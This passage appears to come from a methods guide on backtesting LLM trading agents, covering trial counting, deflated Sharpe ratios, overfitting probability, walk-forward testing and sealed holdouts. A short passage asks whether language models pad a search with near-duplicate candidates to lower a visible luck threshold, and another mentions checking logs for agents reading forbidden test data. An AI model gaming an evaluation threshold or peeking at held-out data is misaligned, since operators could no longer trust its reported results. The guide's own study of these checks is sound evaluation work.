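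*FinMem* (2023) reports the best of three agent settings for each stock without counting the choice as a search. The agent can be cautious, bold or "self-adaptive", which means bold after recent gains and cautious after recent losses. The developers tested all three on five stocks from October 2022 to April 2023, then reported the one with the highest return on each stock over those same months. The self-adaptive setting did best on four stocks and the bold one on Microsoft. The paper states this choice in one sentence, but the rival LLM agents kept their original settings.

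The choice of setting can change returns a lot. In a separate test on Tesla in the second half of 2022, the self-adaptive setting returned 54.7%, the cautious one −12.5% and the bold one −19.4%. Luck alone could explain some of the paper's headline results. Over half a year, an annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the best of three independent settings without skill would average about 1.2. *FinMem* reports 0.23 for Amazon, 0.72 for Coinbase, 1.44 for Microsoft, 2.02 for Netflix and 2.68 for Tesla. The three settings surely made some of the same trades, so 1.2 is an upper estimate, but the Amazon and Coinbase results are no better than luck could produce when picking the best of three settings.

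Like the risk setting, the choice of language model relied partly on test data. The developers compared five models on Tesla from June to December 2022, and they say GPT-4-Turbo's results were a main reason for using it in the five-stock test, which began that October. They also tried four sizes of working memory. Including the risk settings, they tested ten distinct configurations on one stock. *FinMem* averages five runs and tests whether its agent beats the closest rival by a significant margin, but neither step corrects for selecting among those configurations.

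Trials are harder to count for agents that rewrite their own prompts as they trade, such as ATLAS and EvolveTrade. A prompt written in June from the results of January to May can't be fairly tested on January, so the operator can't score it as a separate trial on the full year. Instead, the whole procedure is one trial, including how often the agent rewrites the prompt and how it scores the results. An operator who tries five rewriting schedules has run five trials, however many prompts each schedule produced.

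### Does the winner stay ahead on other data?

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) presents a test of how a setting is selected. The test splits the tuning window into blocks, chooses the best setting on half of the blocks, and checks how that setting ranks on the other half. It repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks into two equal halves. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen setting ranks below the median on the other half.

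Suppose the operator divides the tuning year into four quarters, A to D, and compares four settings by their total percentage return. In quarter A, setting 1 happened to sell a stock just before it crashed.

| | A | B | C | D | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 12 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Setting 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Setting 3 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Setting 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

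Setting 1 wins the year. There are six ways to choose two quarters out of four.

| Choose the best on | Winner | Test on | Winner's rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Setting 1 | C and D | 3rd of 4 |
| A and C | Setting 1 | B and D | 4th |
| A and D | Setting 1 | B and C | 4th |
| B and C | Setting 2 | A and D | 2nd |
| B and D | Setting 2 | A and C | 2nd |
| C and D | Setting 4 | A and B | 4th |

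The winning setting ranks in the bottom half on the held-out data in four of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67%. Setting 1 wins whenever the data used for choosing includes quarter A, but it does badly in the other quarters.

Bailey and colleagues suggest using 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 splits, and the Sharpe ratio as the score. They tried the method on 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on certain days of the month. On random prices, the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version had a ratio of 1.54, and the probability fell to 13%. The two Sharpe ratios are close, so the ratio alone would hardly have distinguished the real pattern from chance.

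The method needs the returns of every trial on the same dates. Leaving out failed trials or adding settings that were obviously going to fail makes the result look better, because either changes what the winner is compared with. If a search improves a strategy step by step, Bailey and colleagues say to include only the final version from each search. A high value doesn't prove that the settings are bad, because if all 100 were equally good, the winner on one half of the dates would often fall below the median on the other. Bailey and colleagues also warn against tuning on this measure, since a search could overfit it too.

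### What happened when a language model searched

*What survives honest evaluation?* applies both measures to searches in which a language model proposed complete strategies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks, with 2017 to 2021 used for tuning and 2022 to 2025 held out. Another experiment covered 39 exchange-traded funds holding stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, with 2007 to 2016 used for tuning and 2017 to 2025 held out.

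| Search | Trials | Best Sharpe ratio in tuning | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Probability of overfitting | Held-out Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks | about 80 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, funds | 20 | 0.37 | – | 0.80 | −0.23 |

GPT-4.1's best stock strategy bet against recent price moves, used unusual trading volume as a second signal, and re-ranked the stocks every month. Its ratio of 1.69 beat the 1.15 from holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The luck threshold for 102 trials was 1.21. Over five years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{5}$, so the strategy beat the threshold by

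$$(1.69-1.21)\times\sqrt{5} \approx 1.07$$

standard errors, which gives the deflated value of 0.86. This is better than a coin flip but short of 0.95. In the held-out years the strategy gained 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%.

Gençay also ran a shorter version of the search five times with GPT-4.1, with 18 trials in each run. All five runs settled on the same type of strategy, which trades when volatility breaks out of its usual range. The winning strategies all made money in the held-out period, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but their deflated values were only 0.15 to 0.29. The agreement between runs is weak evidence that the strategy works, because they used the same model and the same data, and three of the five winning strategies were nearly identical. The strategies also did about as well in the held-out period as holding the stocks in equal amounts,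 which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, or holding an S&P 500 fund, which had 0.67.

The fund experiment shows that a portfolio can make a profit on held-out data by chance. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the nine held-out years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, while the agent's discovery lost 21%. The random portfolio's Sharpe ratio was −0.57 in the tuning period, but anyone who saw only the held-out years might have thought it had some skill.

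### Why the overfitting probability was 0.01 in one failure and 0.80 in another

The probability of backtest overfitting depends on how candidates rank against each other, not on how much they earn. It was 0.01 for GPT-4.1's 102 stock candidates because the winner stayed near the top in almost every split. But most of the candidates lost money, so beating their median is a low standard. The winner could keep its rank in the held-out years even as its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18.

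In the fund search, the best strategy on one half of the data fell below the median on the other half in 80% of splits. This figure can exceed 50% when the candidates have similar results over the whole period, because a candidate that did unusually well in one half must then have done worse than the others in the other half. The winner's ratio was only 0.37, so its lead over the other candidates was small.

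Gençay says that the 0.80 predicted the failure. It did in this case, but I wouldn't rely on the measure as a forecast, because the three searches in the table all failed, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.51 and 0.80. In another small search, the probability was 0.11 and the chosen strategy lost money in both periods. The operator should use the probability to judge whether the ranking is stable, and the deflated Sharpe ratio to judge whether the winner is good enough to matter.

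### A hundred trials can contain eight ideas

Two prompts that differ by one sentence will often produce almost the same trades. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) measured this in 53 further searches, most with about 100 trials. In a typical GPT-4.1 search, more than 60% of candidates had returns that correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of an earlier candidate. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share was about 43%. Based on the correlations among all candidates, 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent streams of returns.

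If the operator's 100 settings fell into eight groups of near-identical settings, the best score expected from luck alone would be about 1.5 instead of 2.5. The deflated value of the winning score, 2.4, would rise from 0.45 to 0.82. The operator should report both deflated values, neither of which reaches 0.95.

Other ways of reducing the count can make luck look much too small. A common formula is

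$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trials. If every pair of settings has a correlation of 0.1, this gives about nine effective trials, and an expected best of 1.5. But the formula describes how precisely we can estimate an average, and the operator picked a maximum. The luckiest of 100 such settings would actually average $\sqrt{0.9}\times 2.53 \approx 2.4$. Using the full count of 100 gives the right answer in this case, because correlated settings have more similar scores, which lowers $V$.

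Near-duplicates can also lower the threshold when it should stay the same. Suppose the operator adds 100 slight variations of an average setting. The number of trials doubles, but the new scores are all close to the mean, so the variance roughly halves. The threshold falls from 2.53 to 1.95, and the winner's deflated value rises from 0.45 to 0.67, even though the operator has learned nothing new about the winner.

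Gençay tested this by adding 30 near-average duplicates to recorded searches, which lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the variance beforehand reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never go down prevented it. There is little evidence that language models exploit this on their own. The share of near-duplicates was 65% when the model could not see the threshold and 69% when it could, with only three runs in each condition. An operator can protect against the problem by removing near-duplicates before calculating $V$.

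White's reality check, published in 2000, doesn't require an estimate of how many trials are independent. It first subtracts each setting's average advantage over a benchmark, so that no setting has an edge. It then redraws blocks of days at random, using the same days for every setting, and records the best result. Thousands of redraws show how often luck alone matches the real winner. Two settings that trade alike also move together in the redraws, so including both adds little to the best result expected from luck. Many terrible settings make White's test too cautious, because it treats each of them as if it might be as good as the benchmark. Hansen's 2005 test reduces this problem by adjusting each setting's result for its volatility and largely ignoring the settings that are clearly worse. Both tests need the returns of every trial, including the failures.

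### Should informed ideas face a lower threshold?

One objection is that the expected-maximum formula assumes trials with no skill, while a language model has learned from a century of research on markets. Gençay's system also prompted the model with economic ideas such as momentum and low volatility. If the model's ideas are better than chance, a correction that treats 100 of them as random guesses could reject good strategies.

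This predicts that a typical proposal would make money and that the best one would beat the luck threshold. Neither happened in the stock searches. Most of GPT-4.1's candidates lost money in the tuning period. The best of Claude Sonnet 5's 80 valid proposals had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, whereas the best of 80 independent strategies without skill would average about 1.1 over five years. Even if the 80 proposals amounted to only eight independent ideas, the best would reach about 0.65 by luck. Trading costs probably explain part of the shortfall, since the formula assumes that strategies without skill break even.

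In 37 of the 53 later searches, the system accepted a candidate only if its Sharpe ratio was above the luck threshold at that point in the search and again at the end. This is much easier than reaching a deflated value of 0.95, and the strategy with a ratio of 1.69 would have passed the final check. Yet 36 of the 37 searches ended without an accepted strategy. The other 16 searches had no threshold, and all of them reported a winner. In the held-out years, the median winner had a Sharpe ratio of −0.22 for GPT-4.1 on stocks, 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 5 on stocks, and −0.13 for GPT-4.1 on funds.

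Informed ideas should also put the best score above the threshold early in the search, before many trials have given luck a chance to raise the score. Gençay tried a rule that stops the search once the threshold has matched or exceeded the best score for three candidates in a row. All three searches with this rule stopped after eight or nine trials. They cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search, and their held-out results were not clearly different from those of full searches.

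These tests can't show that the ideas were worthless. The held-out Sharpe ratios had a margin of error of about ±0.9, so the tests could easily have missed a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6. Such a strategy would need about 11 years of held-out data to reach two standard errors above zero. Gençay also never planted a strategy with a real edge, so we don't know how often the threshold rejects good ones. In an exploratory set of searches that used company accounts, strategies that failed the threshold had held-out ratios of up to 0.77, though the intervals again included zero.

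Informed ideas are also suspect because researchers found momentum and similar strategies by searching past prices, and the ones a model reads about are mostly the ones that worked. When the model proposes such a strategy and backtests it on the same years, it benefits from a search that isn't in the operator's records, so the true number of trials is larger than 100.

A model that proposes good strategies can be held to a lower threshold if the operator asks it to name its best one before any backtest and then tests only that one. With one trial, the luck threshold is zero. Gençay ran a single test of this kind by applying his own rule-based trading system to gold without any search. It gained 34% from 2007 to 2016 and scored 0.85. From 2017 to 2025 it lost 13%, while gold gained 257%.

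## Repeat the test on other periods, assets and settings

Gençay's gold system stopped making money after 2016. Nobody had searched for its best version, so the number of trials can't explain the failure. A strategy can suit the conditions of one period and stop working when they change, so the operator also has to test the winning setting on other years and other stocks, and test slightly altered versions of it.

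### What an agent can learn from a single window

Markets often move in only one direction over a single year. If the 15 stocks rise for most of the tuning year, settings that hold little cash will rank near the top, and a loop that rewrites the prompt will probably add a rule such as "stay fully invested". That year's results would contain no evidence against the rule.

The direction of the market can affect an agent's results far more than randomness in the model. Kim and colleagues ran an agent with a fixed prompt three times in each of three months of 2025. Its average Sharpe ratio was 1.55 in January, −1.66 in another month and 5.88 in September, while the standard deviation across runs within a month was at most 0.63. Published results can also come from periods this short. In *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) point out that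 the Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2 reported for TradingAgents come from three stocks over three months of a rising market.

A few stocks can also produce most of a window's return. Suppose one of the operator's 15 stocks gains 170% and the others gain 5% each. An equal-weighted portfolio of all 15 returns 16%, and 71% of that comes from the one stock. If the agent happened to pick this stock, a setting that allows 20% of the portfolio in one company will beat an otherwise identical setting with a 10% limit. The search will then favour concentrated portfolios because of one company.

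A single shock can have a similar effect. Suppose all 15 stocks fall 12% in one week and recover the next. A rule that buys after large falls makes 15 profitable trades, but because they all come from one event, they provide much less evidence than 15 independent trades would. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of deployed agents, therefore counts market days instead of trades when it tests for significance. For a rule about crashes, the operator should count crashes instead of days, because one crash can last several days.

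### Two agents over twenty years

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far published results hold beyond their original test periods. They built a backtesting framework, FINSABER, and used it to test FinMem and FinAgent, which adds tools and chart reading. Both agents were originally tested on five or six assets over about six months.

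They first reran the window in which FinMem had done well, from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023, with trading commissions included. The table gives total returns.

| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem as published | FinMem rerun, GPT-4o-mini | FinMem rerun, GPT-4o | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% | no trades |
| Netflix | +43.1% | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% | +41.2% |
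| Amazon | −13.3% | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% | −6.1% |
| Microsoft | +21.2% | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% | +21.4% |

These reruns differ from the original FinMem test, which used GPT-4-Turbo and reported the best of three risk settings for each stock. But they show how fragile the results are, because swapping one language model for another turned a gain into a loss on Amazon and a loss into a gain on Microsoft. The FinMem reruns beat buying and holding only on Tesla and Amazon, the two stocks that fell, where keeping some money in cash is enough to do better.

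The best-known result from this work is that FinMem's return on Microsoft changed from positive to negative between two test windows. The published return was 23.3% for the window ending on 10 April 2023, and an appendix gives −22.0% for one ending two months later. Nguyen and Pham describe this as a controlled re-evaluation of FinMem, but Li and colleagues copied the second figure from the paper on FinCon. Several of FinMem's developers later developed FinCon and included FinMem in that paper as a comparison.

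The two figures can't come from the same run. A portfolio that went from a gain of 23.3% to a loss of 22.0% would have fallen by

$$1-\frac{0.780}{1.233}\approx 37\%$$

from its earlier value, yet the longer test reports a maximum drawdown of 29.4%. Microsoft shares also rose over the two extra months. The reversal therefore shows that two separate tests of FinMem gave opposite results in nearly the same months. It doesn't show what two more months of trading would have done to the original agent.

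The long tests are better evidence. Li and colleagues first tested the same four stocks over two-year windows between 2004 and 2024, moving the window forward one year at a time. On Tesla, FinMem returned 42.2% a year and FinAgent 38.6%, against 37.8% for holding the stock. On Netflix, FinMem returned 12.6% and FinAgent 22.5%, against 23.9% for holding. These four companies are famous because they did well, so the test still favours any strategy that buys them.

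To remove that advantage, the researchers drew stocks each year from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. When they picked five stocks at random each year, 91 in all, holding the stocks returned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent returned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. When they picked stocks with strong recent returns, FinAgent returned 14.0%, compared with 9.9% for holding and 3.6% for FinMem. FinAgent's alpha in that test was 6.6% a year, but its p-value was 0.35, so it could easily be luck.

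They also grouped the results by the S&P 500's return in each calendar year, counting a gain of at least 20% as a rising market and a loss of at least 20% as a falling one. These are the average Sharpe ratios.

| Test | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stocks | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Strong recent returns | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rising years | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.12 |
| Falling years | −0.28 | −0.97 | −0.38 |

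Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when prices rise and too aggressive when prices fall. The evidence that they are too cautious is stronger, because it comes from several rising years. Only 2008 counts as a falling year, since the index's loss in 2022 was slightly below the 20% cutoff.

Averaging Sharpe ratios also makes inactive agents look worse than they are. An agent that hardly trades might return 0.1% in a year with a volatility of 0.5%. With the study's risk-free rate of 3%, its Sharpe ratio is (0.1 − 3)/0.5 = −5.8, which can offset the positive ratios from several good years. This probably explains how FinAgent returned an average of 22.5% a year on Netflix with an average Sharpe ratio of −0.42.

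The study covers two agents that could only buy stocks or hold cash, and its long tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. The model's training data probably covered most of the test years, though that should have helped the agents. The results are strong evidence against the published claims for FinMem, but weaker evidence about agents built on current models. However, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested newer models in three different markets and also found no significant alpha.

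### Walk forward through the data

A walk-forward test simulates an operator periodically retuning the agent. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits the method to Robert Pardo, who described it in 1992. Suppose the operator has data from January 2021 to December 2025.

1. Run all 100 settings on 2021 and 2022, and choose the best.
2. Test that setting on January to June 2023.
3. Move everything forward six months. Choose again using July 2021 to June 2023, and test on July to December 2023.
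4. Repeat until the last test, on July to December 2025.

This gives six test periods, which the operator joins into a three-year record. Luck affects the longer record less, just as it inflates scores less over a longer tuning window. Because the chosen setting may differ each time, the record measures the procedure of choosing a setting every six months rather than any one setting. If the choice jumps between very different settings, the ranking is probably mostly noise.

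*The GT-Score* (Sheppert, 2026) reports a larger test, using nine successive splits of data on 50 large US companies from 2010 to 2024. It compares scoring rules by their generalisation ratio, the return in the test period divided by the return in the training period. Choosing strategies by a composite score of performance, significance, consistency and downside risk raised this ratio by 98% compared with the usual scores. But the ratio can improve while profit falls. A strategy that earns 10% in training and 5% in testing has a ratio of 0.5, while one that earns 4% and 3% has a ratio of 0.75.

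Walk-forward tests have a special weakness with language models, because moving the window through 2023, 2024 and 2025 doesn't move the model's training cutoff. If the training data run to the end of 2025, the model may have memorized what happened in all six test periods. The test periods can also all fall within one long rise in the market. And if the operator tries several window lengths and reports the best result, each length counts as another trial.

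### Leave a gap between tuning and testing

Suppose the operator scores each decision by the stock's return over the next 20 trading days. The score for a decision on 20 December 2022 depends on prices up to 20 January 2023. If testing starts on 3 January, the tuning score uses prices from the test period.

The remedy is purging, which means dropping the decisions whose outcomes reach into the test period. Here the last usable decision is on 1 December 2022, and its 20 days end on 30 December. When some of the tuning data come after the test period, the operator should also leave out the first days or weeks after it, because indicators and news from that time still reflect the test period. Xia and colleagues recommend this second gap, called an embargo, in their guidelines for testing trading agents.

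*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* recommends holding out whole windows of time rather than random days, a rule its developers adopted after their own mistakes. If 14 March is used for tuning and 15 March for testing, the same news story may drive both days, so the second is not an independent test.

The gap between a test period and later tuning data should depend on how long the agent retains information. If the agent keeps written lessons indefinitely, no gap is long enough, because it can carry something from a 2023 test into tuning on 2024 data. The operator has to restore its memory to an earlier state instead.

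### Test on every combination of years

A walk-forward test follows history only once. Combinatorial purged cross-validation reuses the same data in many ways. With six years of data, 2020 to 2025, the operator can set aside any two years for testing and tune on the other four. There are

$$\binom{6}{2}=15$$

ways to do this. In one of them, the operator chooses a setting using 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, then tests it on 2020 and 2023, with gaps at each boundary. Every year serves as test data five times, so the results can be arranged into five complete six-year records. The probability of backtest overfitting uses a similar design, but it tunes on half the data and looks only at how the winner ranks.

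The spread between the five records shows how much the result depends on the years used for tuning. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites a 2024 comparison that found this method limits overfitting better than others, although walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation.

However, most of the splits tune on years that come after a test year, which no trader could have done. A search run on 2024 and 2025 may choose settings that favour chipmakers, and those settings may then do well in 2023 because chipmakers also rose that year. The 15 results also share six years of prices, so they are far from 15 independent tests. The method doesn't suit agents such as ATLAS, which rewrite their prompts as they go and need an unbroken sequence of days.

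### Report each kind of market separately

An average over many windows can hide the fact that an agent works in only one kind of market. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose ten windows of about 43 trading days to represent different conditions in Chinese stocks. The index fell 6.5% between 27 May and 25 July 2024 and rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November. But some of the windows overlap, the ten include only one large fall, and the index ended within 1% of where it started in six of them.

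*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compares an agent that has risk controls with buying and holding over four two-year windows, and the better choice changes between windows. From 2021 to 2023 the agent lost 15.9%, while holding lost 34.2%. Holding did better from 2022 to 2024 and from 2023 to 2025. Across all four windows, holding returned 22.1% on average and the agent 9.0%, but the agent's worst drawdown was 37%, compared with 63% for holding. Average return alone is therefore not enough to choose between them, because the choice also depends on how much an investor minds large losses.

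Reporting results separately for rising and falling markets misleads an operator who forgets that those labels come from hindsight. On 9 September 2024, an agent couldn't know that the market would rise 24% over the next two months. If one setting does better in rising markets and another in falling ones, switching between them at the right time requires a forecast, and the operator has to test that forecast too.

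### Useful signals, losing trades

*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) examines a system in which a language model reads each day's news about a company and outputs numbers that describe, for example, how positive and how important the news is and whether the sources conflict. A separate program, trained by reinforcement learning on data from 2023 and 2024, uses these numbers to trade 21 assets.

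Yang tuned the news-reading prompt by trying six versions on data from January 2025. Each version's score was the average daily rank correlation between the model's predictions and the stocks' returns over the next five days, divided by the standard deviation of that correlation. The best prompt scored 0.104, and the original scored −0.024. In February, the winning prompt scored −0.044. This still beat the original's −0.212, but its predictions ranked stocks slightly worse than chance.

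Two of the features showed some predictive value over a longer period. Conflicting news had an average daily rank correlation of 0.040 with later returns, and importance had one of 0.029. The t-statistics were 2.52 and 1.91, but their calculation assumes that the 117 days are independent, and each five-day return overlaps with the next. If the news persists from day to day, the correct t-statistics could be less than half as large.

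Yang then trained the trading program with and without these features, using five random seeds for each version, and tested it on both halves of 2025. The first half included the tariff shock, and the second was calmer. The table gives the average Sharpe ratio and the standard deviation across seeds.

| Information given to the trading program | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
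| Prices only | 0.01 ± 0.62 | 0.81 ± 0.33 |
| Prices and news features | −0.41 ± 0.69 | 1.00 ± 0.85 |
| Prices and economic indicators | −0.01 ± 0.36 | 1.10 ± 0.70 |
| All of them | −0.27 ± 0.28 | 1.04 ± 0.42 |

Adding the news features lowered the average in the first half and raised it in the second, so an operator who tested only one half would have been wrong about the other. Yang's explanation is that news about single companies matters little when tariffs move the whole market. This is plausible, but with five seeds, the difference between the first two rows is only about 1 standard error in the first half and 0.5 in the second. The tuned prompt had also stopped working in February, before the worst of the tariff shock in April. An S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 1.76 in the second half, higher than any version's average.

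The result does show that predicting returns doesn't guarantee trading well. Trading costs can wipe out the profit from a weak correlation, or the trading program can respond to it by taking positions that are too large. The operator should therefore test the complete agent in each period, even if its signals have already passed a separate test.

### When the test windows choose the agent

All these procedures lose their value if the operator uses the results to pick a setting. Suppose the operator takes 100 independent settings without skill and keeps only those that made money in all six half-year test periods. Each has a 1-in-64 chance of passing, so the probability that at least one passes is

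$$1-\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{100}\approx 79\%$$

The survivor would have an impressive record of six profitable periods out of six, and no skill.

Mao and colleagues present EvoQuant as a way to tune strategies robustly. They checked their gains by moving the split between training and test data and by using two other ranges of years. The table shows how much the Sharpe ratio rose after tuning, for four strategies on Chinese stocks and for the one with the largest gain.

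| Test | Average of four strategies | Volume breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, 2020–2025 | +0.83 | +0.98 |
| Shifted split | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2020–2023 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| 2021 onwards | +0.57 | +0.37 |

All four of EvoQuant's strategies improved in every test, and they also improved when the simulator doubled costs. The gains persisted for two strategies on 100 stocks from a list that included delisted companies. A search that had fitted only noise would probably have failed at least some of these tests.

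The tests aren't independent of the search, because EvoQuant ranks its edits partly by out-of-sample results, and the prompt that diagnoses a strategy's weaknesses includes its test Sharpe ratio. The ranges of years also overlap. Volume breakout had the largest gain of any strategy on the original split, but almost none of that gain remained when the split moved.

Experiments that removed parts of EvoQuant suggest that much of its gain comes from selecting which edits to keep. On the volume breakout strategy, random edits raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.65, two-thirds of the full system's gain, when EvoQuant chose which ones to keep. Without the component that makes this choice, the gain fell to 0.13. Selecting edits on test results would produce this pattern, but a good filter that used only earlier data might too. Mao and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by choosing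 edits using data up to the end of 2023 and looking at 2024 and 2025 only afterwards.

The operator can use other periods to reject the winning setting. But if they then test the runner-up on the same periods, those periods become part of the tuning window.

### Small changes that shouldn't matter

A good backtest result should change little when the operator varies something unrelated to the agent's skill, such as its starting day. An agent that trades every fifth day can start on any of five days. If its Sharpe ratio is 2.4 when it starts on a Monday and 0.6 when it starts on a Tuesday, the 2.4 depended on a few well-timed trades. The operator should run all five versions and report their average and range.

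Another easy check is to test neighbouring settings. If the winning agent remembers the last 20 days, memories of 18 and 22 days should give similar results. A sharp drop on either side suggests that the winner was fitted to particular dates. Similar results are weaker evidence against overfitting, because agents with neighbouring settings make many of the same trades and so benefit from the same luck.

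Rewording the prompt matters more for language models than for ordinary trading programs. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) tests 15 rewordings of a prompt that asks a model to play traders reacting to European Central Bank press conferences. Ten make small changes, such as replacing "maximize profit" with "optimize returns", and five reword the instructions more heavily. Each version ran only once, so the test can't separate the effect of the wording from the model's ordinary variation between runs. An operator can separate the two by running each wording several times.

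That variation can be large even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) ran six models five times each, trading Bitcoin through 2025. Any two runs of GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, made the same decision on about 88% of days, yet its returns ranged from roughly +5% to −20%. The agents could only be fully invested or fully in cash, so a single different decision could keep them out of the market for days. An agent that writes a trading rule once and then follows it doesn't have this problem, because its decisions vary only when the model writes a new rule.

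In Wang's benchmark, two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. If the returns are roughly normal, a gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs. To detect a true difference of 2 points between two settings, at two standard errors, the operator would need about

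$$2\times 4.6^2 \approx 42$$

runs of each. Even then, the operator would know only which setting did better in that particular year.

Replacing the stocks can show whether the prompt is fitted to particular companies, which reruns can't. The operator can leave the prompt unchanged and swap the 15 companies for 15 others from the same sectors, chosen from a list that was correct at the start of the year. If the agent's alpha disappears, the prompt may contain rules that suited one or two of the original companies. The operator should choose the replacement lists, start days and wordings before seeing any results, and report them all.

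## Seal a holdout and open it once

By now the operator has used several years of data to choose or reject settings, so the chosen agent's score on any of those years is biased. An unbiased score requires a holdout that has never influenced the agent. The holdout can serve this purpose only once, because it becomes part of the tuning window if the operator reads the result and goes back to tuning.

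### How a second look spoils the data

Suppose the holdout covers one year, and the operator will accept any agent that reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1 on it. An agent without skill has a 16% chance of passing. If the operator responds to each failure by tuning a new agent and testing it on the same year, the chance that a worthless agent passes within five attempts is

$$1-0.84^5\approx 58\%$$

Feedback from the holdout does more damage when the operator uses it to build the agent. Suppose the operator tests 20 independent trading rules on the holdout year, all equally volatile and none with any skill. About ten will make money by luck, with an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, which looks unremarkable. But an agent that trades all ten together will have a ratio of about $\sqrt{10}\times 0.8\approx 2.5$ on the same data, because the profits add up while the fluctuations partly cancel. The best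 of 20 independent agents without skill would have an average ratio of only 1.9. Counting this search as 21 trials would understate it, since 20 yes-or-no answers can lead to $2^{20}$, or about a million, different agents.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced the same effect with random data. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every record a random label, so no method could truly predict the labels more than half the time. Half of the records were training data and half were the holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The combination appeared to predict over 63% of the holdout labels. Each attribute had a chance correlation of only about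 0.015 with the labels, but the 500 correlations added up. The holdout had 10,000 records, about the number of daily returns in 40 years.

### Freeze the agent and lock the data away

Before opening the holdout, the operator should save the prompt, the exact model version, the agent's memory, the assumed trading costs and the rule for passing. If the agent rewrites its own prompt, they should save the starting prompt and the rewriting procedure. They should also decide how many times to run the agent and commit to reporting the average.

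Zhang's research loop enforces this with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The loop hashes the date ranges, costs, trial limit and pass conditions before it tests the first idea, and changing any of them starts a new campaign. Even so, one campaign's specification, kept in a temporary folder, had disappeared by the time Zhang wanted to open the holdout. Zhang rebuilt it and confirmed that it reproduced the earlier Sharpe ratio to six decimals before going ahead.

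The agent also mustn't be able to read the holdout while it searches. Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026), in *Report2Alpha-Bench*, relied on instructions not to read the test data, then searched the logs and found no violations. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, took the safer approach of collecting the holdout data only after the agent had finished.

An operator who wants more than one attempt can limit what each attempt reveals. Suppose they allow five attempts, learn only "pass" or "fail" each time, and stop at the first pass. Every failed attempt returns the same answer, so it can't suggest how to change the next version, and the chance of a false pass is at most five times the chance for one attempt. To keep the total at 5%, each attempt may have a 1% chance, which raises the Sharpe ratio needed to pass on a one-year holdout from 1.64 to 2.33. This limit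 holds only if the operator doesn't look at the trades or daily returns between attempts. More generally, Dwork and colleagues prove that $k$ yes-or-no answers can multiply the chance of a false pass by at most $2^k$.

Records of access matter because people forget, or are tempted to forget, how often they opened the holdout. In Zhang's system, the program that runs the search can't open it. A person has to request access, and the system writes a permanent receipt before it reads any data. If the test then crashes, the holdout still counts as used, so nobody can glimpse a bad result and restart the test. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, which exposes any later deletion or edit. But these controls protect only this copy of the data, and anyone can get the same prices elsewhere.

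Sometimes it is better not to open the holdout. In one campaign, every rule had lost money in validation, so Zhang left the holdout unopened because no result could have changed the decision. In another, Zhang opened the holdout after measuring trading costs on only one night. The strategy failed, and the data could not be used again for a better-prepared test.

### A holdout that can answer many questions

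Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a method that lets developers reuse a holdout. It works on averages of scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct predictions.

1. The developer submits a version, and the program computes its average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
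3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

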